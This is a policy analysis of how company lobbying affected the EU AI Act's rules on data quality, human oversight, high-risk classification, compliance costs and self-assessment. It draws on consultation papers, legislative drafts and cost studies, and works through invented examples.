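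The employer can ask applicants for their ethnicity and explain that answering is optional. If a fifth of each group agrees, it will have data on 40 qualified minority applicants and 160 from the majority. This is enough to notice the gap between 8% and 28%. But if the real rates were 11% and 16%, the margin of error on the gap would be about 12 percentage points either way, so chance could easily hide or reverse the difference. The volunteers may also be unrepresentative, because people who have experienced discrimination might be the least willing to tell an employer about their background.

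Article 4a does not remove this difficulty. It lets the employer process the data, but it gives applicants no duty to provide them.

A third party that applicants trust, such as a university or a statistics office, could collect the ethnicity data, receive the software's decisions from the employer and report only the error rate for each group. The employer would never learn any individual's ethnicity. This seems the most promising arrangement, but it costs money, and a small employer may have too few applicants for a useful result. The third party also needs its own legal basis, often consent, so it may face the same shortage of volunteers.

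Article 4a prevents an employer that collected the data under the new permission from giving them to an outside tester, because the fourth safeguard forbids transmitting them to other parties. It is unclear whether "other parties" includes a contractor that works on the employer's instructions. The safeguard reduces the risk of leaks, but it may keep the data with the employer, which has the most reason not to find a problem.

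Testing without special category data is therefore possible but often not good enough. An employer that finds a large gap using invented applicants or proxies has good reason to act, but it learns much less from finding no gap. When a test finds no gap, a regulator should be as sceptical of a company's claim that its software is fair as of a claim that it was unable to check.

### Data "free of errors and complete"

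Companies won more on data quality. The 2021 proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". IBM objected to this wording, which then changed as follows:

| Text | Requirement on errors and completeness |
|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | "free of errors and complete" |
| IBM's comments, 2021 | "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry standards" |
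| Council, December 2022 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" and "as complete as possible" for the intended purpose |
| 2024 Act | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose |

Companies were right that no provider could have met the original wording's requirement for error-free and complete data if it was read literally. A record of thousands of past job applications will contain wrong dates and misread CVs, and no set of past applicants includes every kind of person who might apply. The Commission is unlikely to have meant the requirement literally, because under its own preamble completeness depended on the system's intended purpose.

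Like the companies, the national governments in the Council and Parliament rejected an absolute standard, and each replaced it. Parliament's version contains four consecutive words from IBM's comments, "appropriately vetted for errors". This is fairly good evidence that the phrase came from industry, though another organisation may have passed it on. The phrase is not in the final Act, which uses the Council's wording. The governments had agreed on that wording six months before Parliament adopted its text, and it doesn't resemble IBM's.

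The Act is also stricter than IBM's version. Under IBM's wording, a provider that ran the usual checks would have complied even if it left in errors it could have removed, and the industry would have had a large say in what those checks were. Under the Act, the provider has to get as close to error-free data as it can. Companies obtained a standard they could meet, which is a reasonable correction, but not one they could satisfy just by following a procedure. The 2026 amendment did not change this standard.

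Accurate data do not guarantee fair software. If an employer's recruiters turned down qualified minority applicants for years, software trained on an accurate record of their decisions will learn to do the same. Alongside the softer rule on errors, the Act kept a requirement that data be "sufficiently representative". That requirement addresses this problem more directly, but a provider can hardly show that its data represent an ethnic minority if it doesn't know who in the data belongs to one.

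## Did companies win looser rules on human oversight?

Companies got slightly looser wording, but deployers also got a new duty. The 2021 proposal required the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. The 2024 Act requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Most of the companies' arguments were about delay and concerned a form of oversight that Article 14, the Act's human oversight rule, requires for only one kind of system.

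### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Human oversight can take several forms. A person may have to approve each decision before it takes effect. A person may instead watch the system as it acts alone, with the power to stop it. Or a person may review decisions afterwards, by checking a sample or answering complaints.

The Commission's 2020 White Paper gave examples of three kinds of human oversight. Only a human should be able to refuse someone social security benefits, a driverless car should have a stop button, and someone refused a credit card by software should be able to ask for a human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene.

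The costs of these arrangements differ enormously. Take an invented bank that handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud filter blocks 2,000 payments, including 800 of the fraudulent ones. If a person needs two minutes to check a payment and works seven hours a day, the bank needs:

| Form of oversight | What people check | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | All 1,000,000 payments | About 4,800 people |
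| Later review | The 2,000 blocked payments | About 10 people |
| Monitoring | The share of payments that the filter blocks | One person on duty at a time |

Even with 4,800 reviewers, approval would not work, because customers would have to wait at the till for at least two minutes and EU law requires banks to complete an instant transfer within ten seconds.

Monitoring takes little work by comparison. The filter normally blocks 0.2% of payments, or about 83 an hour. If a faulty update raises this to 5%, the filter will block nearly 2,100 an hour. Someone who notices and restores the old version within ten minutes can limit the damage to about 350 blocked payments.

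But this person will not notice that the filter has always blocked too many honest customers from one district, because the rate never changes. A later review of blocked payments could reveal this, but too late to help a customer who needed to buy a train ticket.

The Act's list of high-risk uses exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, so a real fraud filter would probably not have to comply with Article 14. Many of the listed uses involve much slower decisions. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 job applicants would take an employer 167 hours, roughly a month of work for one person, and applicants are used to waiting that long. The companies' argument about speed is therefore strong for payments or machinery but fairly weak for hiring, school admissions or benefits.

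### The case against compulsory review

The fullest version of the argument is in Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated paper that collects the company's positions. Google urges regulators to be cautious about making human oversight compulsory. It argues that having a person review each output could slow a system down, let more people see sensitive data, and lower accuracy if the reviewers lacked expertise or were more biased than the software. At worst, review could endanger people by delaying an automatic safety override, such as a car's emergency brake, which would be useless if it had to wait for the driver's approval.

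Google accepted that a person might approve each output in critical but non-urgent medical diagnosis, and it wanted reviewers to have thorough training. But it objected to assuming that more human control always means less risk, since an overseer may be tired, drunk or prejudiced.

In 2020, DIGITALEUROPE opposed a single list of measures for all high-risk uses. It argued that software that predicts collisions on a production line needs different safeguards from software that may disadvantage an ethnic group. It also wanted risk assessments to take into account how much human oversight a system has. That seems reasonable if the oversight works, but otherwise a company could lower its risk rating by employing people who approve everything. DIGITALEUROPE suggested that the law could require professional users of high-risk systems to have certain skills, which would help prevent this.

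In 2021, IBM objected that no developer could guarantee that a user would "fully understand" a system. This is literally true, because even the developers of a large neural network can't fully explain its behaviour. But a bank employee can oversee credit-scoring software without understanding it fully. The employee does need to know when its scores are unreliable, for example for people who have recently moved from abroad, and a provider can test for that and explain it.

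The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) did not mention oversight when it commented on regulation in the White Paper questionnaire. Its comments, published in *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), covered subjects such as liability, the definition of high risk, labels and self-assessment.

Google also argued that regulators should hold AI to the same standard as the people it replaces. Civil society groups could use the same principle to ask for more oversight. The digital rights group CDT accepted in *Center for Democracy & Technology’s Response to the European Commission Consultation* (2020) that AI could improve speed and accuracy, but wanted it to face at least as much oversight as humans do. A loan officer has a manager, an auditor and customers who can appeal, so equal treatment would still mean overseeing the software.

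### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Whether review lowers accuracy depends on how many mistakes the reviewers correct and how many they add. Suppose software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of these mistakes, and wrongly overturn a share *w* of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + w(1-e)$$

Say the reviewers correct 40% of mistakes and wrongly overturn 4% of correct decisions. If the software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, they correct 20 and add 38, which leaves 68. If it makes 200 mistakes, they correct 80 and add 32, which leaves 152. The same people make good software worse and poor software better. (This counts all mistakes equally. A company might accept a few more errors overall if its reviewers caught the most harmful ones.)

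*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found much the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Google's warning about accuracy therefore has good support for systems that already outperform their reviewers, but a company would have to show that its own system does so.

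People also defer to software that is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

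The most relevant experiment for the AI Act comes from the Commission's own research centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) tested how 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. The professionals followed advice from a discriminatory system as often as advice from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

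This is a serious problem for anyone who expects Article 14 to protect job applicants. A reviewer who sees one application at a time can't notice a gap between groups like the one in the earlier hiring example, because each rejection may look reasonable. Finding the gap requires comparing many decisions, and a later review is much better suited to that than approving each decision separately.

Long use of AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI use was the cause, people who are competent to oversee a system when they start using it may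 become less so over time.

### Weak reviewers as an argument for either side

Companies can cite these studies to argue that compulsory oversight costs money and achieves little, while trade unions can cite them to argue that reviewers need more time, better training and the authority to disagree. The studies can't settle this because most of them measure how people perform under given conditions, not under better ones. The results for experienced radiologists suggest that training helps but won't be enough by itself.

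Another weakness in the case for dropping the duty is that the studies are mostly about spotting individual mistakes, which is a different task from noticing that a whole system is malfunctioning. In the payments example, the person on duty only has to notice that the filter is blocking 25 times as many payments as usual, not judge each one. People can do that fairly well with the help of an alarm. Reviewers' poor performance is a reason to doubt the value of having people approve each decision, but hardly a reason to remove their power to stop a system.

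A company could also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check, and record how many the staff catch. An employer could add applications with known errors to those its reviewers check. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, the employer would have to improve their working conditions or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

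AI Now, a New York research institute, argued in its comments on the White Paper that rules on oversight should not depend on whether a system is "solely automated". If a rule applies only to fully automated decisions, companies may try to avoid it by adding a person who approves every decision. AI Now also argued that impact assessments should examine whether a system allows meaningful oversight at all.

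EU privacy law has such a rule, and the Court of Justice has limited this way of avoiding it. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), the court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

When nobody can meaningfully oversee a system, a company can either rely on other safeguards, such as accuracy tests before release, or not use the system for that purpose. Google's argument supports relying on other safeguards for an emergency brake, which engineers can test thousands of times. It is much less persuasive for software that ranks asylum claims, because there is often no agreed right answer to test against.

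### From "fully understand" to "properly understand"

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the Act's human-centred approach to the White Paper and the EU's earlier AI strategy. The 2021 proposal already contained the basic duty, and legislators later changed the details.

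| Subject | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What overseers can understand | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| When they need the listed abilities | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| How extensive the measures must be | No general standard | In proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context |
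| Stopping the system | A "stop" button or similar procedure | The same, but the system must halt "in a safe state" |
| Remote biometric identification | Two people must verify and confirm a match | Two competent, trained people with authority must do so separately, with exceptions |

These versions don't require a person to approve every decision, except in biometric identification. They do require that overseers be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A company can meet most of these requirements through monitoring and spot checks if those suit the system. Google's objection to compulsory approval was reasonable while the White Paper's options were open, but it doesn't apply to most of what the Commission later proposed.

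The law firm Schoenherr (2024) published a near-final text that labels many passages by the institution whose draft the negotiators used. The passages containing "properly understand" and "appropriate and proportionate" are both labelled as the Council's. But each label covers a whole passage, so the negotiators may have chosen a word such as "properly" themselves. The final wording, reproduced in *Article 14*, drops "to the circumstances", which was in the near-final text.

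Parliament, like the Council, wanted oversight to match the risk. A table of drafts from the Council of the EU (2023) shows that Parliament wanted oversight to take account of a system's risks, level of automation and context, and the final text contains a similar clause. In 2020, DIGITALEUROPE asked for measures in proportion to the risk, but the Commission's White Paper also called for this in its general approach, and proportionality is a basic principle of EU law. The companies' requests may have helped, but legislators had enough reason to write this clause without them.

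IBM has a slightly better claim to have got "fully understand" removed, because it objected to those exact words. But the objection was an obvious one, the replacement didn't come from IBM's comments, and no document shows that a government acted on them. The change also matters less than it might seem. A provider still has to make sure that a bank employee can understand the system's limits that matter for credit scoring, and under the old wording it would have had trouble proving in court that anyone "fully" understood a system.

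Parliament came closest to Google's position in its June 2023 version, which included an exception to the stop button where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The 2024 Act has no such exception and requires a stop that leaves the system in a safe state, which deals with the danger of halting a machine mid-movement. This is better than Parliament's exception, because a provider could have used a general exception for "performance" to avoid building a stop function whenever stopping was inconvenient.

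Parliament also wanted overseers to have enough knowledge of AI, and the support and authority to do their job. The negotiators left this out of Article 14, which binds providers, but Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that buys hiring software therefore can't comply just by telling a junior recruiter to approve the software's output. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain this duty.

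### Two people for every face

The Act requires approval of each decision for only one use, remote biometric identification. Two people must separately check a match, for example between a passer-by and a list of wanted people, before anyone acts on it.

If each person wrongly confirms 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm 36%. In practice, a second check helps less than that, because both people see the same two similar faces and know what the system suggested. They will often make the same mistake, so the true figure will be between 36% and 60%.

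The rule also has a large exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. These are among the most important uses of the technology, and a false match in them can lead to an arrest. Schoenherr does not mark where the exception came from. It mainly helps police forces and border agencies, so national governments had a clear interest in it. Companies that sell the systems also benefit, since a product that needs fewer staff is easier to sell, but Google and DIGITALEUROPE had argued for a different kind of looser rule.

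### What companies still wanted in 2025

In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) asked what companies wanted changed in the final text of the Act. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study. The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants in October. They spoke to companies of various sizes, from banking, healthcare, manufacturing and other sectors, and to civil society organisations. Two researchers then sorted the answers into themes they drew from the interviews.

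Companies complained mainly about overlapping laws, repeated paperwork, unclear responsibilities and a lack of guidance. Human oversight was not one of the main themes. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German rules on how banks manage risk. Tiplu, which makes medical software, wanted one inspection covering both the AI Act and the law on medical devices. SAP, the German software company, said it might have to report the same incident under several laws. Some companies also wanted more time to comply.

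Article 14 will apply to the recruitment software firm Empion, because software that selects job applicants is high-risk. Its head of research said that the Act's requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that the firm had long documented its systems as a matter of good engineering. Empion had an incentive to sound well prepared because it was speaking under its own name, but it could have complained about oversight at no greater risk than N26 or SAP took.

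Hacker and colleagues propose changes to the provider rules on data, accuracy and monitoring after sale, but make no separate proposal on Article 14. They also suggest changes to deployers' duties under Article 26, one of which is to appoint overseers.

Fifteen interviews can't show how common a complaint is. The researchers chose participants for their variety, not to represent all companies, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and helped through its networks. The high-risk rules also did not yet apply, so few companies can have known what it costs to staff oversight as the Act requires. Still, the companies had the chance to say that human oversight was slowing them down, and it evidently wasn't their main complaint.

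The 2026 amendment postponed Article 14 along with the other high-risk rules but kept its central requirement of effective human oversight. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new dates above the unchanged requirement.

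## Did companies narrow the class of high-risk systems?

A provider whose product falls outside the high-risk class avoids the requirements on human oversight, data, documentation, accuracy and conformity assessment. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) calls these duties the Act's "most burdensome obligations". For many firms, the boundary of the class therefore mattered more than the wording of any single duty.

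The class of high-risk systems became narrower in some ways. Legislators adopted a tighter definition of AI and an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, both of which companies had requested. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and legislators also added new uses to the high-risk list.

### What would the label cost?

Most of the cost figures in this debate come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In it, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, who worked at CEPS and two consultancies, estimated for the Commission what compliance would cost. They imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, split each requirement into tasks, estimated how long the tasks would take a normally efficient firm, and priced the time at €32 an hour. With outside services and extra staff,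 the total came to €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the development cost. The most expensive item was robustness and accuracy, at €10,733, and the cheapest was training data, at €2,763.

A provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how it designs, tests and monitors its products. A firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

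ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) gave much larger figures, calculated by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. ITIF is an American think tank supported by large technology companies. Mueller announced the result in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce then cited the Center's findings in a letter to the Commission.

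CEPS objected to this use of its researchers' work. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), it wrote that the estimate "grossly exaggerates the cost of the AI Act". It suspected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems. The arithmetic fits. The upper forecast in the 2021 study puts EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025 at about €182 billion, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion. The same study's tables give the following totals for these five years:

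| What the calculation covers | EU cost, 2021–25 (upper forecast) |
|---|---|
| All AI systems | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, minus work that firms would do without the law | €24.2 billion |
| The 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk, minus the same work | €2.4 billion |

Renda and colleagues had calculated the cost of rules covering all AI because the Commission was considering such rules. Mueller's figure of €31 billion was therefore close to the cost of a law that the Commission had already rejected.

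Mueller defended the estimate in an exchange with the Commission that Tech Monitor reported. He called the 10% share arbitrary and said that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. But the Act lists specific uses, not whole sectors. CEPS pointed out that in education, the draft covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets access. Even if 35% of AI were high-risk, the same method would give about €10.8 billion over five years, a third of the headline figure.

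Mueller was right that the 10% was an assumption. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the German initiative appliedAI, assessed more than 100 systems from companies' marketing, production, purchasing and other departments. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. If 18% of systems were high-risk instead of 10%, the upper estimate for 2025 would rise from €726 million to about €1.3 billion. The sample may not represent the whole market, and appliedAI worked from drafts that did not yet contain the final exemption. But firms that can't tell whether their products are high-risk have a problem regardless of the average cost.

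The 2021 study may also have underestimated some costs. Renda and colleagues left out external legal advice, and companies told them that an hourly rate of €32 was too low. Haataja and Bryson discussed Mueller's analysis and criticised the Commission's in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* None of these figures includes benefits. In *The AI Act*, published by the small-firm association DIGITAL SME, Pellegrino asked for a European study to estimate them.

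Companies and their allies most often repeated a figure for the cost to a small firm. Mueller wrote that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. CEPS thought that Mueller had simply added the one-off cost of setting up a quality management system (€330,000) to the yearly cost of maintaining it (€71,400). Only a firm without such a system pays both. If its profit is €1 million, maintenance takes about 7% of that in later years. The Commission called the €400,000 case "truly exceptional" because most of the companies concerned already had such systems. Mueller replied that this would favour established firms over newcomers. This is a good point, since start-ups are the firms most likely to have no system yet.

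People kept using the figures after CEPS's correction. ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission's Proposed AI Act on SMEs* repeated the €400,000 figure for a firm with no working quality system. In March 2026, during the debate on the amendment, DIGITALEUROPE's director general published an article headlined *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). It again warned of "up to 40% of profits", this time with a newer German estimate that put a small firm's initial costs as high as €600,000. The article itself gives the cost of complying with the AI Act as €3.3 billion a year, the same as the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025.

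Cost was less prominent in the original consultation than this dispute suggests. Renda and colleagues also read 408 position papers on the White Paper, and up to 84% did not explicitly mention the cost of regulation. Even among the papers from businesses, up to 74% did not mention it. The definition of "high-risk" came up more often than any other subject, and at least 74 papers called it unclear or in need of improvement.

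### A narrower definition of AI

The 2021 proposal defined AI as software developed with any technique on an attached list. The list included machine learning, but also logic-based methods, "statistical approaches", and search and optimisation. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2021) argued that a program that calculates an average would count as AI. Glauner, a German professor of AI, had argued against the draft to members of the German and French parliaments. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argued that such a broad definition would create significant costs for ordinary software.

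This complaint was correct about the wording but overstated the consequences. A program that averages temperatures for a weather website would have been AI under the draft, but not high-risk, so the main requirements would not have applied. The definition mattered for simple software used for a purpose the draft listed as high-risk, such as a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by their average test score. A narrower definition, like IBM's proposal, could exempt this kind of software from those requirements.

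In the 2020 papers that Renda and colleagues read, at least 24 business respondents called the definition of AI too broad and five called it too narrow. Among academics and NGOs, at least 14 called it too narrow and five called it too broad.

| Text | What counts as AI |
|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Software developed with a listed technique, including statistical approaches |
| Council, December 2022 | A system with "elements of autonomy" that uses machine learning or logic-based methods to infer how to reach its objectives |
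| Parliament, June 2023 | A machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and generates outputs that influence its surroundings |
| 2024 Act | Much the same as Parliament's, but the system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs |

The Council and Parliament also moved the definition out of the annex, so that the Commission could not change it alone, as KI Bundesverband noted.

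Industry groups wanted to narrow the definition further. KI Bundesverband proposed covering only systems trained on data. In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked for a definition that required "learning capability". The final wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 6 Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, does not require a system to learn. But the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the spreadsheet is probably outside the Act. BDI had wanted limits of this kind in the article itself, because a preamble is not binding.

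Companies got a clearly narrower definition than the first draft's, but not the one they proposed. Parliament took its wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. BDI had asked for compatibility with the OECD, but European governments belong to the OECD and had their own reasons to share a definition with the United States and Japan.

### When is a listed system exempt?

Under the 2021 proposal, a system was automatically high-risk if its intended use appeared in Annex III. The same duties would have applied to software that sorted job applications by language as to software that rejected applicants. Retorio, a member of KI Bundesverband, feared that its video training could be high-risk even if an employer used it only to teach staff about compliance.

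The Council and Parliament each added a second test. The Council exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that wanted this exemption had to notify the authorities and give them three months to object. BDI welcomed the Council's exemption but opposed Parliament's procedure, which it said would burden regulators and providers.

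KI Bundesverband supported an exemption but called Parliament's definition of "significant risk" a tautology, since it began with "a risk that is significant". The association suggested comparing the software with a person who does the same task, and applying stricter rules only if the software is riskier. This comparison is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out scale. A biased recruiter affects applicants to one company, while software with the same bias may affect applicants to hundreds.

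The final Article 6(3), quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a listed system that poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, this applies if the system does any of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
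- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. In EU privacy law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

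Suppose a software firm sells several tools to employers:

| What the tool does | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies degrees and past jobs from CVs into a standard table | Probably | This is a narrow procedural task, and the tool evaluates nobody |
| Improves the wording of rejection letters that a recruiter has drafted | Probably | The recruiter has already made the decision |
| Flags unusual hiring decisions for a manager to review | Perhaps | It detects deviations, but it may be profiling the recruiters |
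| Discards applications that lack a required licence | Doubtful | The check is simple, but it decides who stays in the process |
| Scores applicants on how well they are likely to do the job | No | This is profiling |

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 support the first row. According to the law firm Freshfields, they list converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The fourth tool would have a better claim if it only flagged the missing licence and a recruiter then asked the applicant about it.

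The scoring tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, human intervention does not by itself take a system out of the class. The firm can't avoid this classification by calling the tool a "document sorter" either. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI* says providers must describe a system's purpose consistently in all their materials and cannot rely on disclaimers. Freshfields adds that if the firm combines its tools in one product, only a genuinely separable part that does not contribute to the high-risk purpose can stay outside the class.

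The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. This makes it much less useful to companies than it first appears, because many of the listed uses, including hiring, grading, credit scoring and benefits, consist mainly of evaluating people. Companies got an exemption for clerical tools, which is reasonable, but not for the products that most worried their critics.

It is hard to say how much of this relief was due to companies, because at least one government also asked, in a Council of the EU working paper, for duties to follow "the level of possible harmful effects". BDI's paper is weak evidence of influence. BDI assumed that only ideas already in one of the three drafts could succeed, so on most points it chose the draft it liked best. The final text was bound to match many of those choices, whether or not BDI influenced it.

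### Should providers judge their own systems?

The Act lets the provider decide whether its system qualifies for the exemption. In October 2023, Parliament's legal service advised against the version then under negotiation. It warned that leaving the classification to providers would create legal uncertainty and conflict with the Act's aim of controlling high-risk systems. The month before, more than 100 civil society organisations had asked legislators to return to the automatic rule in the 2021 proposal.

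Their main argument was that providers have an incentive to decide their own systems are exempt, because this saves them a great deal of money. Two providers with the same product may also reach different answers, and a rejected applicant will rarely know that anyone made such a decision. Corporate Europe Observatory presented the change as a lobbying success for technology companies and reported that 66% of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests. Like the earlier meeting records, this figure shows how much access corporate interests had, but not how much they influenced the Act.

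Companies replied that prior approval would be out of proportion to the risk. If a regulator had to confirm every exemption, it would spend much of its time on tools that reformat CVs. The delay would also hurt small firms most. A survey quoted by KI Bundesverband found that German AI start-ups had three employees on average, and a firm that small may have no other product to sell while it waits for approval. But such a firm probably has no lawyer, so it is also more likely to misjudge whether its system is exempt.

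The negotiators dropped the waiting period and kept some checks. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) explains. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. This seems a fair compromise if authorities examine a sample of the registered exemptions. If they don't, the critics' argument about incentives remains largely unanswered.

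### Self-assessment instead of outside checks

The provider of a high-risk system must establish that the system meets the requirements, and Article 43 determines whether the provider can do this alone. The Commission's 2020 White Paper had suggested that outside bodies could carry out such checks. In a reply quoted by Renda and colleagues, the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the need for approval would be a "significant bottleneck". Google and DIGITALEUROPE asked for self-assessment. In the free-text answers about checking compliance, 32 respondents wanted independent external assessments and 29 wanted to avoid overly burdensome procedures. The 32 included car makers, as well as NGOs that had coordinated their replies.

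The 2021 proposal allowed self-assessment in seven of the eight areas in Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider needed an assessment by an outside body unless it had followed official standards. The 2024 Act kept this arrangement, so companies' comments on the draft at most helped to preserve it. Their earlier lobbying may have helped to create it. Schyns notes that large technology companies had pressed the Commission for self-assessment while it was writing the proposal. Requiring outside assessment was also difficult in practice, as Renda and colleagues found that qualified inspection bodies were "in extremely short supply" and had trouble even estimating a price without clear requirements.

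A provider saves far more by leaving the high-risk class than by assessing its own system. The 2021 study estimated that an outside examination would cost €16,800 to €23,000 per system, including €14,400 to €18,200 for the inspectors. A provider that assesses itself avoids that fee and the wait, but still has to meet every requirement and run a quality management system.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe wanted outside audits for all high-risk systems and called it unacceptable to leave the assessment to profit-oriented businesses. Its case is strongest where the people affected cannot notice a fault. Somebody will investigate if a machine injures workers, but when hiring software wrongly rejects qualified people, each of them sees only one rejection. The provider's own assessment may be the only systematic check on such software before it goes on sale.

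### Where companies lost

KI Bundesverband wanted to cut Annex III down to crucial areas such as critical infrastructure and essential services, and objected to the "blanket classification" of systems in education and employment. The credit agency Equifax and the payments company Mastercard argued against treating all creditworthiness assessments as high-risk. Legislators kept education, employment and credit scoring on the list. They also added emotion recognition in general, the monitoring of students during exams, risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and systems meant to influence elections. In 2021, a European doctors' organisation had asked for insurance premiums to be covered. Negotiators did, however, drop Parliament's proposal to list the recommender systems of large online platforms.

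Companies also lost on registration. The 2021 proposal required providers to register their high-risk systems in an EU database. The 2024 Act extended this requirement to systems that providers consider exempt. Bitkom opposed the extension, and the 2026 amendment revisited it.

The fundamental rights impact assessment was another new duty. It requires an organisation to work out whom a high-risk system might harm, and what to do about it, before using the system. NGOs had asked for such assessments in 2020, but the 2021 proposal did not include them. Parliament added them in 2023 for nearly all deployers of high-risk systems. BDI called this an "unjustified market entry barrier" and asked for it to be deleted or clarified, arguing that providers would already examine risks to fundamental rights. But some of those risks depend on facts that only the deployer knows. A firm that sells hiring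 software can't tell which applicants a particular employer attracts, or whether that employer's recruiters ever overrule the software.

Legislators kept the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 but limited it to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses software to score job applicants must carry out an assessment, while a supermarket chain using the same software does not have to.

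## What rules did developers of general-purpose models obtain?

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. It attached duties to a system's intended purpose, and a model that can write poems, summarise contracts and rank job applicants has no single purpose. A small firm that built hiring software on the language model GPT-3 would have been the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for training data it had never seen, while GPT-3's developer OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, would have had no duties for the model.

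Developers wanted to keep something close to this arrangement, but the 2024 Act has a separate chapter on their models. For most models, that chapter requires little more than documentation and respect for copyright. Only developers of the most capable models have heavier duties, some of which the Code of Practice later made stricter.

### Should the duties follow the model or its use?

Google and Microsoft continued to argue that the strictest duties should fall on whoever uses a model for a high-risk purpose. Minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* show that Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".

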